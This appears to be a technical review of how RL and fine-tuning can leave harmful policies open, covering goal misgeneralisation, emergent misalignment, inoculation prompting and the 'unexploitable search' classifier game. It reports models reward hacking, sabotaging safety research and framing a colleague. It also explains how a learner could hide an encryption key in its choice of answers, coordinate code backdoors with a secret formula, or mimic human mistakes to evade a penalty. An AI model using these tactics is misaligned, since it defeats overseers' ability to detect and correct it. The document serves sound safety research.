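A model can give a narrow range of answers without doing harm. The colourings in ModeBench are all equally good, so a user who wants one correct colouring loses nothing if the model always gives the same one. Safety becomes a concern when the checker accepts bad answers as well as good ones, because the model could settle on the bad ones.

Suppose a coding model gets a reward if its program passes some tests. On one task, 18% of the base model's programs pass and are secure, 2% pass but contain a security hole, and 80% fail. With the failed programs removed, the filtered model writes secure programs 90% of the time and insecure ones 10%. The penalty has preserved the nine-to-one ratio of secure to insecure programs, but insecure programs are now five times as common as before.

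In general, the penalised optimum can make a behaviour at most $1/A_1$ times as common as in the base model, where $A_1$ is the base model's pass rate on the task. The pass/fail reward alone gives no such guarantee, since a model that always writes insecure programs also gets the maximum reward. The guarantee is weakest on difficult tasks. If the base model passes 1% of the time, a harmful behaviour that appears in one of its 10,000 answers could rise to one in 100.

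Between policies that earn equal reward, the penalty favours the one closest to the base model, so it preserves both good and bad habits. If the base model usually explains its code, and explained programs pass as often as others, the optimum keeps the explanations. It also keeps a habit of ignoring errors if programs that ignore errors pass as often as others. Habits that help an answer pass become more common, even if the designer doesn't want them.

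A larger $\beta$ does not improve the ratio of good to bad accepted answers at the optimum. With $\beta=0.5$, the coding model would write insecure programs only 6.5% of the time, but this is because 35% of its programs would fail the tests. Among the programs that pass, the ratio of secure to insecure would still be nine to one.

If training instead follows the softmax pattern, the outcome depends on which kind of answer is more likely at the start. If a single secure program starts at 18% and a single insecure one at 2%, the insecure one would gradually disappear. If they start at 8% and 12%, the insecure one would take over. Concentration can therefore remove a rare flaw or make a common one universal, and the designer cannot tell which has happened by measuring the loss of variety.

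The experiments on variety contain no harmful answers, so they cannot show how often either case occurs. *Retaining by Doing* comes closer, because the tasks it uses to measure forgetting include two sets of safety tests. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably lower the average score on those tasks, which fits the idea that a model keeps the good habits it starts with. But the average could hide a change in the safety scores, and the tests measure safety outside the training task, not whether the answers that earned reward were harmful.

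A designer who relies on the penalty should therefore examine the base model's accepted answers, task by task, before training starts. If too many are bad, the designer can correct the base model and use the corrected version as both the starting point and the reference. In the coding example, if insecure programs fell from 2% to 0.2% of the base model's output and secure ones stayed at 18%, the insecure share in the filtered model would fall from 10% to about 1.1%.

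## Testing for differences that training never showed

In the coding example, the designer can look for insecure programs among the base model's accepted answers because the training tasks elicit them. Other differences between policies never appear in training, so the designer has to build new cases that reveal them.

### Equal return in training, unequal payoff later

Let a level $\theta$ be one complete case, such as a maze with a particular layout, and let $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ be the distributions of levels in training and in use. $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from $\Lambda$, and $F(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the designer's payoff. The problem is a pair of policies with

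$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})=V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})\quad\text{but}\quad F(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})>F(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

Even when the reward is exactly right, so that $F=V$, the training distribution can leave out the levels on which that reward would separate the policies. In the grid with twenty best routes, the reward itself left out something the designer cared about.

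Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of training mazes. Ignoring discounting and any cheese reached on the way to the corner, a policy of going to the cheese always returns 1, and a policy of going to the corner returns $1-\alpha$ on average. At $\alpha=0$ the two policies tie exactly, and longer training cannot break the tie. At $\alpha=0.01$, a learner that stops 0.01 short of the maximum may still go to the corner. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, going to the cheese still returns 1 but going to the corner returns 0.

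### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if it had been maximising a different reward.

Their main example is the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, while the rest of the level varied. In the test levels, the researchers put the coin at random places the agent could reach. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

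The score alone can hide such differences. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for coins collected by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it were invisible, so they may not have ignored it completely.

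When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its usual location.

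Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't heading for it, but not what it is heading for. At least three policies fit the training levels:

| Policy | Training level | Coin moved | Coin moved, end wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | reaches coin | reaches coin | reaches coin |
| Go to the end wall | reaches coin | stops at wall | stops at wall |
| Keep moving right | reaches coin | stops at wall | goes through wall |

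Only the last test separates the second policy from the third. Langosco and colleagues ran this test, and the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The agent was an actor-critic learner, and its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so someone who had inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Sometimes the designer has to decide which behaviour is right before they can interpret a test. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but the training reward was consistent with either choice.

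### Training against the largest regret

If a few unusual levels can break the tie, a training method might search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with regret, which is the return a policy gives up on a level compared with the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

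Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\theta}\ G(\pi;\theta).$$

In the mouse example with $\alpha=0.01$, the corner policy loses only 0.01 reward on average, but its regret is 1 on any level where the cheese is outside the corner. An adversary that picks high-regret levels would keep choosing those levels until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

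High regret is a better target for the adversary than low return. Some mazes may have no path to the cheese, so every policy has a return of 0 and a regret of 0 on them. An adversary that looked for the lowest return could choose those mazes forever and teach the mouse nothing, but one that looked for high regret would have no reason to choose them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Returns lie between 0 and 1. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal (such as reaching the corner) earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible on that level. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and $\beta$ of deployment. On the remaining levels, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

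The first theorem concerns ordinary training. If $\alpha\le\epsilon$, some policy within $\epsilon$ of the maximum training return is optimal for the proxy in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere stays within $\epsilon$ in training because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so at most $\alpha$ on average. With $\alpha=\epsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, a policy that looks 99% successful in training could lose more than 0.45 in deployment. Like the pessimistic value, the theorem establishes what could happen but not how likely it is.

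According to the second theorem, any policy within $\epsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\epsilon$ of the best true return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ is. The policy can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy could act optimally on every level and have zero regret. A policy within $\epsilon$ of this optimum has regret of at most $\epsilon$ on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. If the policy sees only part of the level, the bound must also include any unavoidable regret.

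### How well the search works in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three kinds of 15 by 15 maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

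With ordinary training, the mouse reliably pursued the true goal in the corner and key mazes only once distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. In the dish maze, 1% was enough, and longer training helped slightly.

They compared this with two search methods. One stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, both methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. When ACCEL could use the exact best return for each level, it worked well in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

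The best possible return on a level is rarely known exactly, so practical versions estimate regret by comparing the current return with the highest return seen so far on that level. This fails if the learner has never done well on the level. When the key maze has only three chests, a mouse seldom opens many of them by chance, so the estimated best return is too low and the regret looks small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

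The search must also be able to reach distinguishing levels. At $\alpha=0$, methods that only replay or slightly alter ordinary levels never find one, although ACCEL could if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The designer must also trust the reward on rare levels, where its errors are most likely to have gone unnoticed.

Minimax regret training takes the worst case over environments, whereas the pessimistic value takes it over maximisers. The difference matters if the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. In the grid with twenty best routes, every shortest route has zero regret, including the eleven worth nothing to the designer, so even perfect minimax regret training could return any of those eleven.

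### Narrow and general solutions to the same fine-tuning data

The same problem arises when language models learn from example answers, where training reduces the error on those examples (the training loss) instead of increasing the return. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged could fit the same examples, so fitting them does not require the broader change in behaviour.

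Training still seems more likely to produce the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues which found that general misalignment is much easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment, judged by efficiency and stability. This tendency may not depend much on the topic of the data. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found that different narrow datasets change a model's weights in similar directions.

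Zhang and colleagues asked whether a different schedule of step sizes could lead to a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs where one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. None of the 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* stood out in this way. The largest such difference shrank steadily as the researchers asked more test questions, which suggests that much of it was sampling noise. Models that fitted the harmful data better usually behaved worse elsewhere.

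This search covered schedules for one model and one dataset, so it doesn't rule out narrow solutions. It does suggest that a designer is unlikely to find one by adjusting step sizes.

### Changing the training prompt

Changing the prompts in the training data has a larger effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When they kept the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, then removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

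Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. The softmax calculation gives a rough idea of the effect. When a model learns from an example, the push on the score of the demonstrated choice is one minus that choice's current probability. The push is 0.99 if the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, but falls to 0.05 if the instruction raises that to 95%. The instruction leaves the push towards capitals as strong as before.

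Tan and colleagues used the same method to reduce emergent misalignment. They told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, which greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code and on two other datasets. The models kept the narrow habit, so the result is close to the narrow solution that ordinary training fails to produce. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour had no such effect in the insecure code experiment.

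Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the narrow habit itself in *Inoculation Prompting*, a concurrent paper with the same main title. They trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the visible test by cheating, with prompts that asked for such programs. With two of their four prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often under normal instructions than it had before training. Unrelated instructions did much worse. Wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt much less effective. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

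### The same reward hacking, with different consequences

An example from reinforcement learning matches the tie defined above more closely. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the checker, for example by ending a program before the tests run. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's production training environments also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described the hacks as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since used this technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

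An independent replication supports the main result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They ran each condition five times. Models that learned to cheat under an ordinary prompt became more misaligned, while those that learned under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

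Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. One of the three tests had already shown some misalignment before reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when that test was excluded. A designer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have predicted the opposite result.

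Other replications are less encouraging. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models often learned to hack, but wider misalignment varied between models and tests. Contrary to Anthropic's result, a prompt that asked the model to hack produced the most misalignment on average. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this difference.

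For supervised training, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. But removing an unwanted behaviour does not always produce the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

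Inoculation deliberately leaves a gap in the training distribution. If every training prompt contains the inoculation instruction, training never scores the model's behaviour without it. The designer is relying on the training process to produce a model that also behaves well when the instruction is absent.

Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come simply from the change of prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a habit from appearing when the prompt is absent. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt reduced this effect, so both good and bad habits carried over more. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

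Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the bad behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training data. They also tested two other common remedies, mixing in harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. The table gives rates of misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% (user bored on a fishing trip) |
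| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for stated teaching purposes | near 0% | 7.1% (request mentions a class) |

The first row covers a single question and its fishing version, and the others are averages over several questions. The cued answers showed the same broad misalignment as before and weren't limited to code or fish, so the remedies had hidden some of the misalignment instead of removing it.

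For inoculated models, the cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, some of the training answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it triggered the behaviour.

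These were small supervised experiments, which may explain why Anthropic's results look better. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers and usually writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both features. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Neither change removed the problem, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

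Leaving some training examples without the instruction may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that using varied neutral prompts for part of the data reduced average leakage of bad habits across six experiments. This puts some ordinary prompts back into the training distribution.

### A test procedure

The first step is to list policies that would earn about the same reward in training. The designer can look for features that always accompany reward, such as the coin's position or an instruction in the prompt, and write down what a policy following each one would do. For a coding model trained with an inoculation prompt, the list might include a policy that always solves problems honestly when the prompt is absent, one that cheats whenever the tests are weak, and one that behaves well until a request resembles the training prompt. The designer should check the list against the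 training data, because a feature that sometimes appears without reward gives the learner some evidence against following it.

Next, for each pair of policies, the designer builds at least one case where the two would act differently, and decides in advance which action is right. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to separate the intended policy from the other two, but separating those two from each other required a passable wall. Each case also needs a baseline, such as the score of an agent that ignores the coin, or the score of the same language model before training.

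For a language model, the test cases should include the exact training instruction, paraphrases of it, its opposite, ordinary requests in the same format as the training data, and tasks in which the model acts through tools. In Anthropic's study, safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it on some tool-use tasks. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose test prompts that look unrelated to the training prompt. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that brought a suppressed behaviour back tended to produce internal activity similar to the training prompt's. Similarity of internal activity predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording.

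Superficial differences between cases can distort the result. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect came from the length of the example answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that scores for identical answers can change with the judge or the threshold. The designer should match the cases for length and format, and use the same judge throughout.

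The whole procedure then has to run on several models trained from different random seeds, because their behaviour can differ widely. Given the same mild role-playing prompt, some of Dubiński and colleagues' models showed the Hitler persona in none of their answers, and others showed it in 90%. In one of Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the same 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another.

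A handful of seeds gives only weak evidence. If a fifth of training runs produce a bad policy, five runs will all look clean 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5%. Comparing two training methods can take fewer runs if the difference is large. Jose and Stastny's four runs with synthetic documents all scored higher than the five without them. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so a separation this complete would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Repeated runs help designers judge the reward and the training method, but the model they deploy also needs its own tests.

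Passing the test puts an upper bound on how often the model is likely to fail on similar cases. If a model gives no bad answers in 800 independent trials, the designer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that mix of prompts is below about 0.37%. That still allows up to about 3,700 failures in a million similar requests, and it gives no bound for prompts with a cue that nobody thought to include. A pass also doesn't show that the model has the intended goal, because it rules out only the listed policies that would have failed.

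If a model fails and the designer adds the failed cases to its training data, those cases can no longer serve as an independent test. The designer needs new cases with different cues. Later training can also make a model fail tests it once passed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model without a system prompt could cause habits it later learned under a special prompt to spread more widely. The designer should therefore retest a model after such training, even if it passed before.

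## Randomising over the choices a reward leaves open

Tests catch only the policies that someone thought to look for. A designer can also try to remove the learner's freedom to choose among good answers, which would limit even harmful policies that nobody thought of. Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025), of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), propose a training game for this purpose in *Unexploitable search*. They consider tasks such as coding and research advice, where many different answers earn a high reward. A learner with a second objective can pick whichever of those answers serve it, across thousands of queries. Hilton et al. call this the exploitable search problem. Their setting is "low-stakes", meaning that no single answer can cause a catastrophe but many together might, for example if each program a model writes makes a later attack a little easier.

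### Two versions of the problem

Let $R(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, be the visible reward for giving the answer $y$ to the query $x$. The best possible reward may be too hard to reach, so Hilton and colleagues use an agent with near-optimal average reward as their standard. They consider learners whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of that agent's, so near-ties count as well as exact ties.

In one version of the problem, the learner has a secret reward $S(x,y)$ and maximises its average while losing at most $\epsilon$ of the visible reward. In the other, the learner holds extra information $z$, unrelated to the query, and encodes it in its choice of answer. The measure of success is the channel capacity, the number of bits per answer that a reader who knows the code can recover. With four equally good answers to every query, the learner can send two bits per answer, so 128 answers can leak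 a 256-bit encryption key.

The secret reward matters most for safety, but the channel version has the advantage that nobody has to specify $S$. Hilton and colleagues say that blocking the channel roughly blocks the secret reward too, because a learner that cannot steer its answers to carry a message will find it hard to steer them towards anything else. The block is only rough because a learner forced to give one fixed answer sends no message, but that answer may be harmful.

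Some policies that appear to tie on reward actually earn different rewards. The post's example is an AI that gives sound research advice but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that if the designer compares two pieces of advice and only one mentions the oversight, that one should earn more. The commenter's central case is instead an answer that does well on everything the designer can check but also contains a flaw such as a subtle security hole. A co-author of the post replied that an omission can still go unpunished if the missing point is very hard to explain, or if the harm comes from several steps that each look fine.

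### The classifier game

The game has two players, the learner and a challenger (Alice and Bob in the post). For each query, it goes as follows:

1. The challenger fixes a classifier, a rule that flags some answers and clears the rest, and keeps it hidden from the learner.
2. The learner answers.
3. If the classifier clears the answer, the learner wins.
4. If the classifier flags the answer, the challenger has to produce another answer that scores about as well and that the classifier clears. The challenger wins if it can do this, and otherwise the learner wins.

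The last step stops the challenger from flagging every good answer. The rules don't require flagged answers to be harmful, although the post calls them "evil". The challenger wins by predicting what the learner will say, so the learner has to be unpredictable, which should make it hard for the learner to serve any particular hidden objective.

Suppose the reward is pass/fail, $m$ answers pass, and both players have unlimited computing power. The challenger's best strategy is to pick one accepted answer at random, clear it and flag all the others. It can then always offer the cleared answer, and the learner wins only if it gives the same one, which happens with probability $1/m$. The learner's best strategy is to give all $m$ answers equally often. If it gave one less often, the challenger could win more often by clearing only that one. In the post's formula, each classifier singles out one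 answer, which must be the one it clears, because a challenger that flagged only one answer would win just $1/m$ of the time. At equilibrium, the learner splits evenly over the accepted answers, which is also what uniform-correct training aims for.

To get from an even split to a safety guarantee, Hilton and colleagues assume that near every bad answer there is a good one with similar visible reward (the "symmetric solutions assumption"). This would be true if every bad answer were a good answer with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. They conclude that at least half of the learner's answers are good, but this follows only if each bad answer is paired with a different good one. If three flawed programs are all variants of the same secure program, the assumption as stated holds, but an even split among the four gives secure code only a quarter of the time.

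### Four accepted programs, two of them harmful

Suppose the tests accept four programs. P and Q are secure, and P′ and Q′ are the same two programs with a security hole.

| Learner's answers | Challenger's best choice of cleared program | Challenger wins | Programs with a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| always P′ | any other | 100% | 100% |
| P′ and Q′ equally | P or Q | 100% | 100% |
| P and Q equally | P′ or Q′ | 100% | 0% |
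| all four equally | any | 75% | 50% |

A learner that writes only secure code does as badly in this game as one that writes none. If the designer gets 1 for a secure program and 0 otherwise, the game raises the payoff from 0, the pessimistic value, to 0.5. This is an improvement only over a learner that writes secure code less than half the time. In the earlier coding example, 90% of the base model's accepted programs were already secure, an average payoff of 0.9.

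Giving sound answers half the time may be enough if the harm requires many flawed answers. If an attack needs holes in ten particular programs, and each independently has a hole half the time, the attack has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. But the equilibrium concerns one query at a time and doesn't require the answers to different queries to be independent. A learner could base all ten choices on one bit that it computes from the date with a secret formula. Each program would still have a hole half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but the holes would always occur together, so the attack would have a 1 in 2 chance of working.

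An even split doesn't close the hidden channel either. A learner can use the bits of an encryption key to choose among the four programs, and because those bits look random, it will give each program about equally often. Hilton and colleagues write that sampling answers in proportion to their reward leaves no room for hidden information, but this holds only if the random draws are independent of everything the learner knows.

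### Entropy bonuses and random hashes

Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same behaviour as maximising entropy among the best answers. They still reject a plain entropy bonus because they expect the exact optimum to be unreachable in most cases, and a learner that falls short of it can get most of the bonus without becoming any safer.

Suppose a program has ten variables and the learner can give each one any of eight names. The names provide 30 bits of entropy, and the choice between a secure program and one with a security hole provides one more. A learner that always includes the hole but picks names at random has 30 of the 31 available bits. With an entropy weight of 0.01, the missing bit lowers its reward by only about 0.007.

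Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are trained to sample answers in proportion to their reward, face the same difficulty. *GFlowRL* reports stable training of this kind for large reasoning models, including one with 14 billion parameters, so these methods are becoming practical. But stable training doesn't mean the model has reached the optimum.

Another idea, from theoretical computer science, is for the designer to pick a random hash function, which turns any answer into a string of $k$ bits, and accept only answers whose hash is all zeros. Each extra bit rules out about half of the remaining answers, so the designer can raise $k$ until the learner has no choice left. But finding an answer with the right hash takes about $2^k$ attempts, and Hilton and colleagues expect $k$ to run into the thousands in practice, since a model can vary the spacing, comments and names across hundreds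 of lines of code. A smaller $k$ doesn't protect the designer. In the example with 31 bits of freedom, a 20-bit hash takes about a million attempts and still leaves about 2,000 programs, half of them with the hole.

### Short prompts as classifiers

The game is meant to improve on entropy by limiting which classifiers the challenger can use. Hilton and colleagues suggest using short prompts as the classifiers. A prompt flags an answer if a base model assigns the answer a lower probability with the prompt than without it, so "Write secure code" would flag programs with security holes. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so the learner gains nothing by renaming them and has to vary something that a prompt can describe.

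Hilton and colleagues expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on individual tokens, assuming that short enough prompts can describe every property that matters for safety and distinguish every kind of harmful answer. They also point out a new risk that a challenger and a learner with the same bad goals might collude by deliberately not exploring some answers.

### The negation objection

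The main objection in the discussion is that the challenger can reverse any classifier. The prompt "Write insecure code" is as short as "Write secure code", and it flags the secure programs. The challenger would use this reversed prompt against a learner that always writes secure code, and would win every time. The learner would then have to write insecure code half the time, even if it would otherwise have written none.

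Limiting the classifiers can therefore do harm. If one accepted program in 100 has a security hole, choosing evenly among them gives insecure code 1% of the time. If the challenger has only the two prompts, the equilibrium rate is 50%, because the learner must make both kinds of program equally likely. The designer could forbid the reversed prompt, but a designer who knows which prompt to forbid can reward secure code directly, without the game. The commenter saw no way to reduce the harm from half the time to almost never.

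One of the authors replied that good answers should greatly outnumber bad ones, so a learner that always gives good answers is already close to an even split. The commenter objected that this relies on the exact maximum-entropy solution, which the restricted classifiers were supposed to make unnecessary. The author agreed that restricted classifiers are a different case, but argued that reversal should matter less than it seems because the challenger prefers classifiers that clear as few answers as possible.

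This helps when the prompts distinguish more groups of secure programs than of insecure ones. Suppose the challenger has nine prompts that each clear a different group of 11 secure programs, and one that clears only the program with the hole. At equilibrium the learner gives each of the ten groups a probability of 10%, so the rate of insecure code falls from 50% to 10%. If the prompts also distinguish many kinds of hole, so that there are nine groups of secure programs and nine of insecure ones, the rate returns to 50%.

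### Three levels of safety

The same author then separated three requirements, from weakest to strongest, each with its own assumption about the classifiers.

| Requirement | What it asks of the learner | What the classifiers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| No mode collapse | cover almost all reasonable answers, such as the experiments that sensible prompts would lead to | enough variety that giving almost every classifier's cleared answers some probability is sufficient |
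| Low correlation between side objectives | not serve the same hidden objective query after query | pressure to spread any harm over many objectives |
| High stakes | rarely serve any harmful objective | many more classifiers that clear only harmless answers |

The author expects the first two to be achievable. An answer can rarely satisfy many specific demands at once, such as drawing on several particular papers, and one that served many harmful objectives should look bad enough for the ordinary reward or an audit to catch it. But the author doubts that prompts meet the high-stakes condition for backdoors in code, and concedes that this is essentially the negation objection. Even a low correlation between objectives depends on independent choices, since a learner with a shared secret can change its objective from day to day and still serve the same one in every program it writes on a given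 day.

### Staying close to what a human would write

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prefers a KL penalty towards human behaviour over one towards a base model, because the base model might itself have hidden aims or be much less capable than a human. In his version, a human takes over partway through the learner's answer and continues it as effectively and safely as they can. Developers train a second model to imitate these continuations and penalise the learner for departing from it.

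As with a base model, the penalised optimum keeps the reference's proportions among accepted answers. If human programmers would write P, Q, P′ and Q′ in the proportions 48 : 48 : 2 : 2, the learner writes a hole 4% of the time instead of 50%. The penalty is much larger for elaborate tricks than for ordinary mistakes. With a weight of 0.05, always including a flaw that appears in 2% of human programs incurs a penalty of about 0.2. Always using a trick that a human would write once in a trillion programs incurs a penalty of about 1.4, more than the whole pass/fail reward. A learner with a hidden objective would therefore do best to use flaws that people often introduce by accident.

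*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why the human has to continue the model's text instead of writing whole answers. A model trained only on complete human answers may notice a mistake in its own text that no human would make, infer that nobody is training it on this answer, and behave badly from then on. Human continuations of AI-written text remove this clue. The write-up suggests that a human add about 200 words at a time, but the pieces may have to be much shorter when the imitator serves as the reference for a reinforcement learner, because the learner's text is easier to recognise as non-human. Shorter pieces make the human data more expensive.

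The author who replied to Greenblatt was mainly concerned that the method needs a steady supply of human work and that it may hold the learner back once the learner is more capable than people. The author also asked how long training would take to correct a model that starts out malicious. For example, if the opening of a program already imports an insecure package, the human has to continue from there. The author could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method given cheap access to sufficiently capable humans.

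Games provide some evidence that a penalty for departing from human play needn't limit a learner to imitation. In chess and Go, *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* found that search with such a penalty played better than imitation alone and predicted strong humans' moves more accurately.

Another problem is that the imitator is only an estimate of the human. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that in unfamiliar situations a cautious imitator gives some probability to actions the human would never take, and that a reinforcement learner will exploit this. Suppose the human would take an action once in a billion times, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Always taking that action then adds about 4.6 nats to the divergence from the imitator, compared with 20.7 if the divergence were measured from the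 human. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

### What has been tested

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the classifier game. The post's chart, which shows the game limiting a hidden reward where an entropy penalty fails to, is an illustration that uses invented data. In May 2025, UK AISI listed a formal definition of unexploitable search and a test on tasks with a hidden adversarial objective as open problems. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* also calls for a simple benchmark and for comparisons between GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and diversity games. It mentions no earlier work on these questions.

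Experiments on a simpler skill suggest that current models would struggle to play the equilibrium without help. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter, and the other models almost always did when they reasoned first. When shown their earlier choices, some models alternated or filled quotas, which an opponent can also predict. Giving the models a random number tool reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

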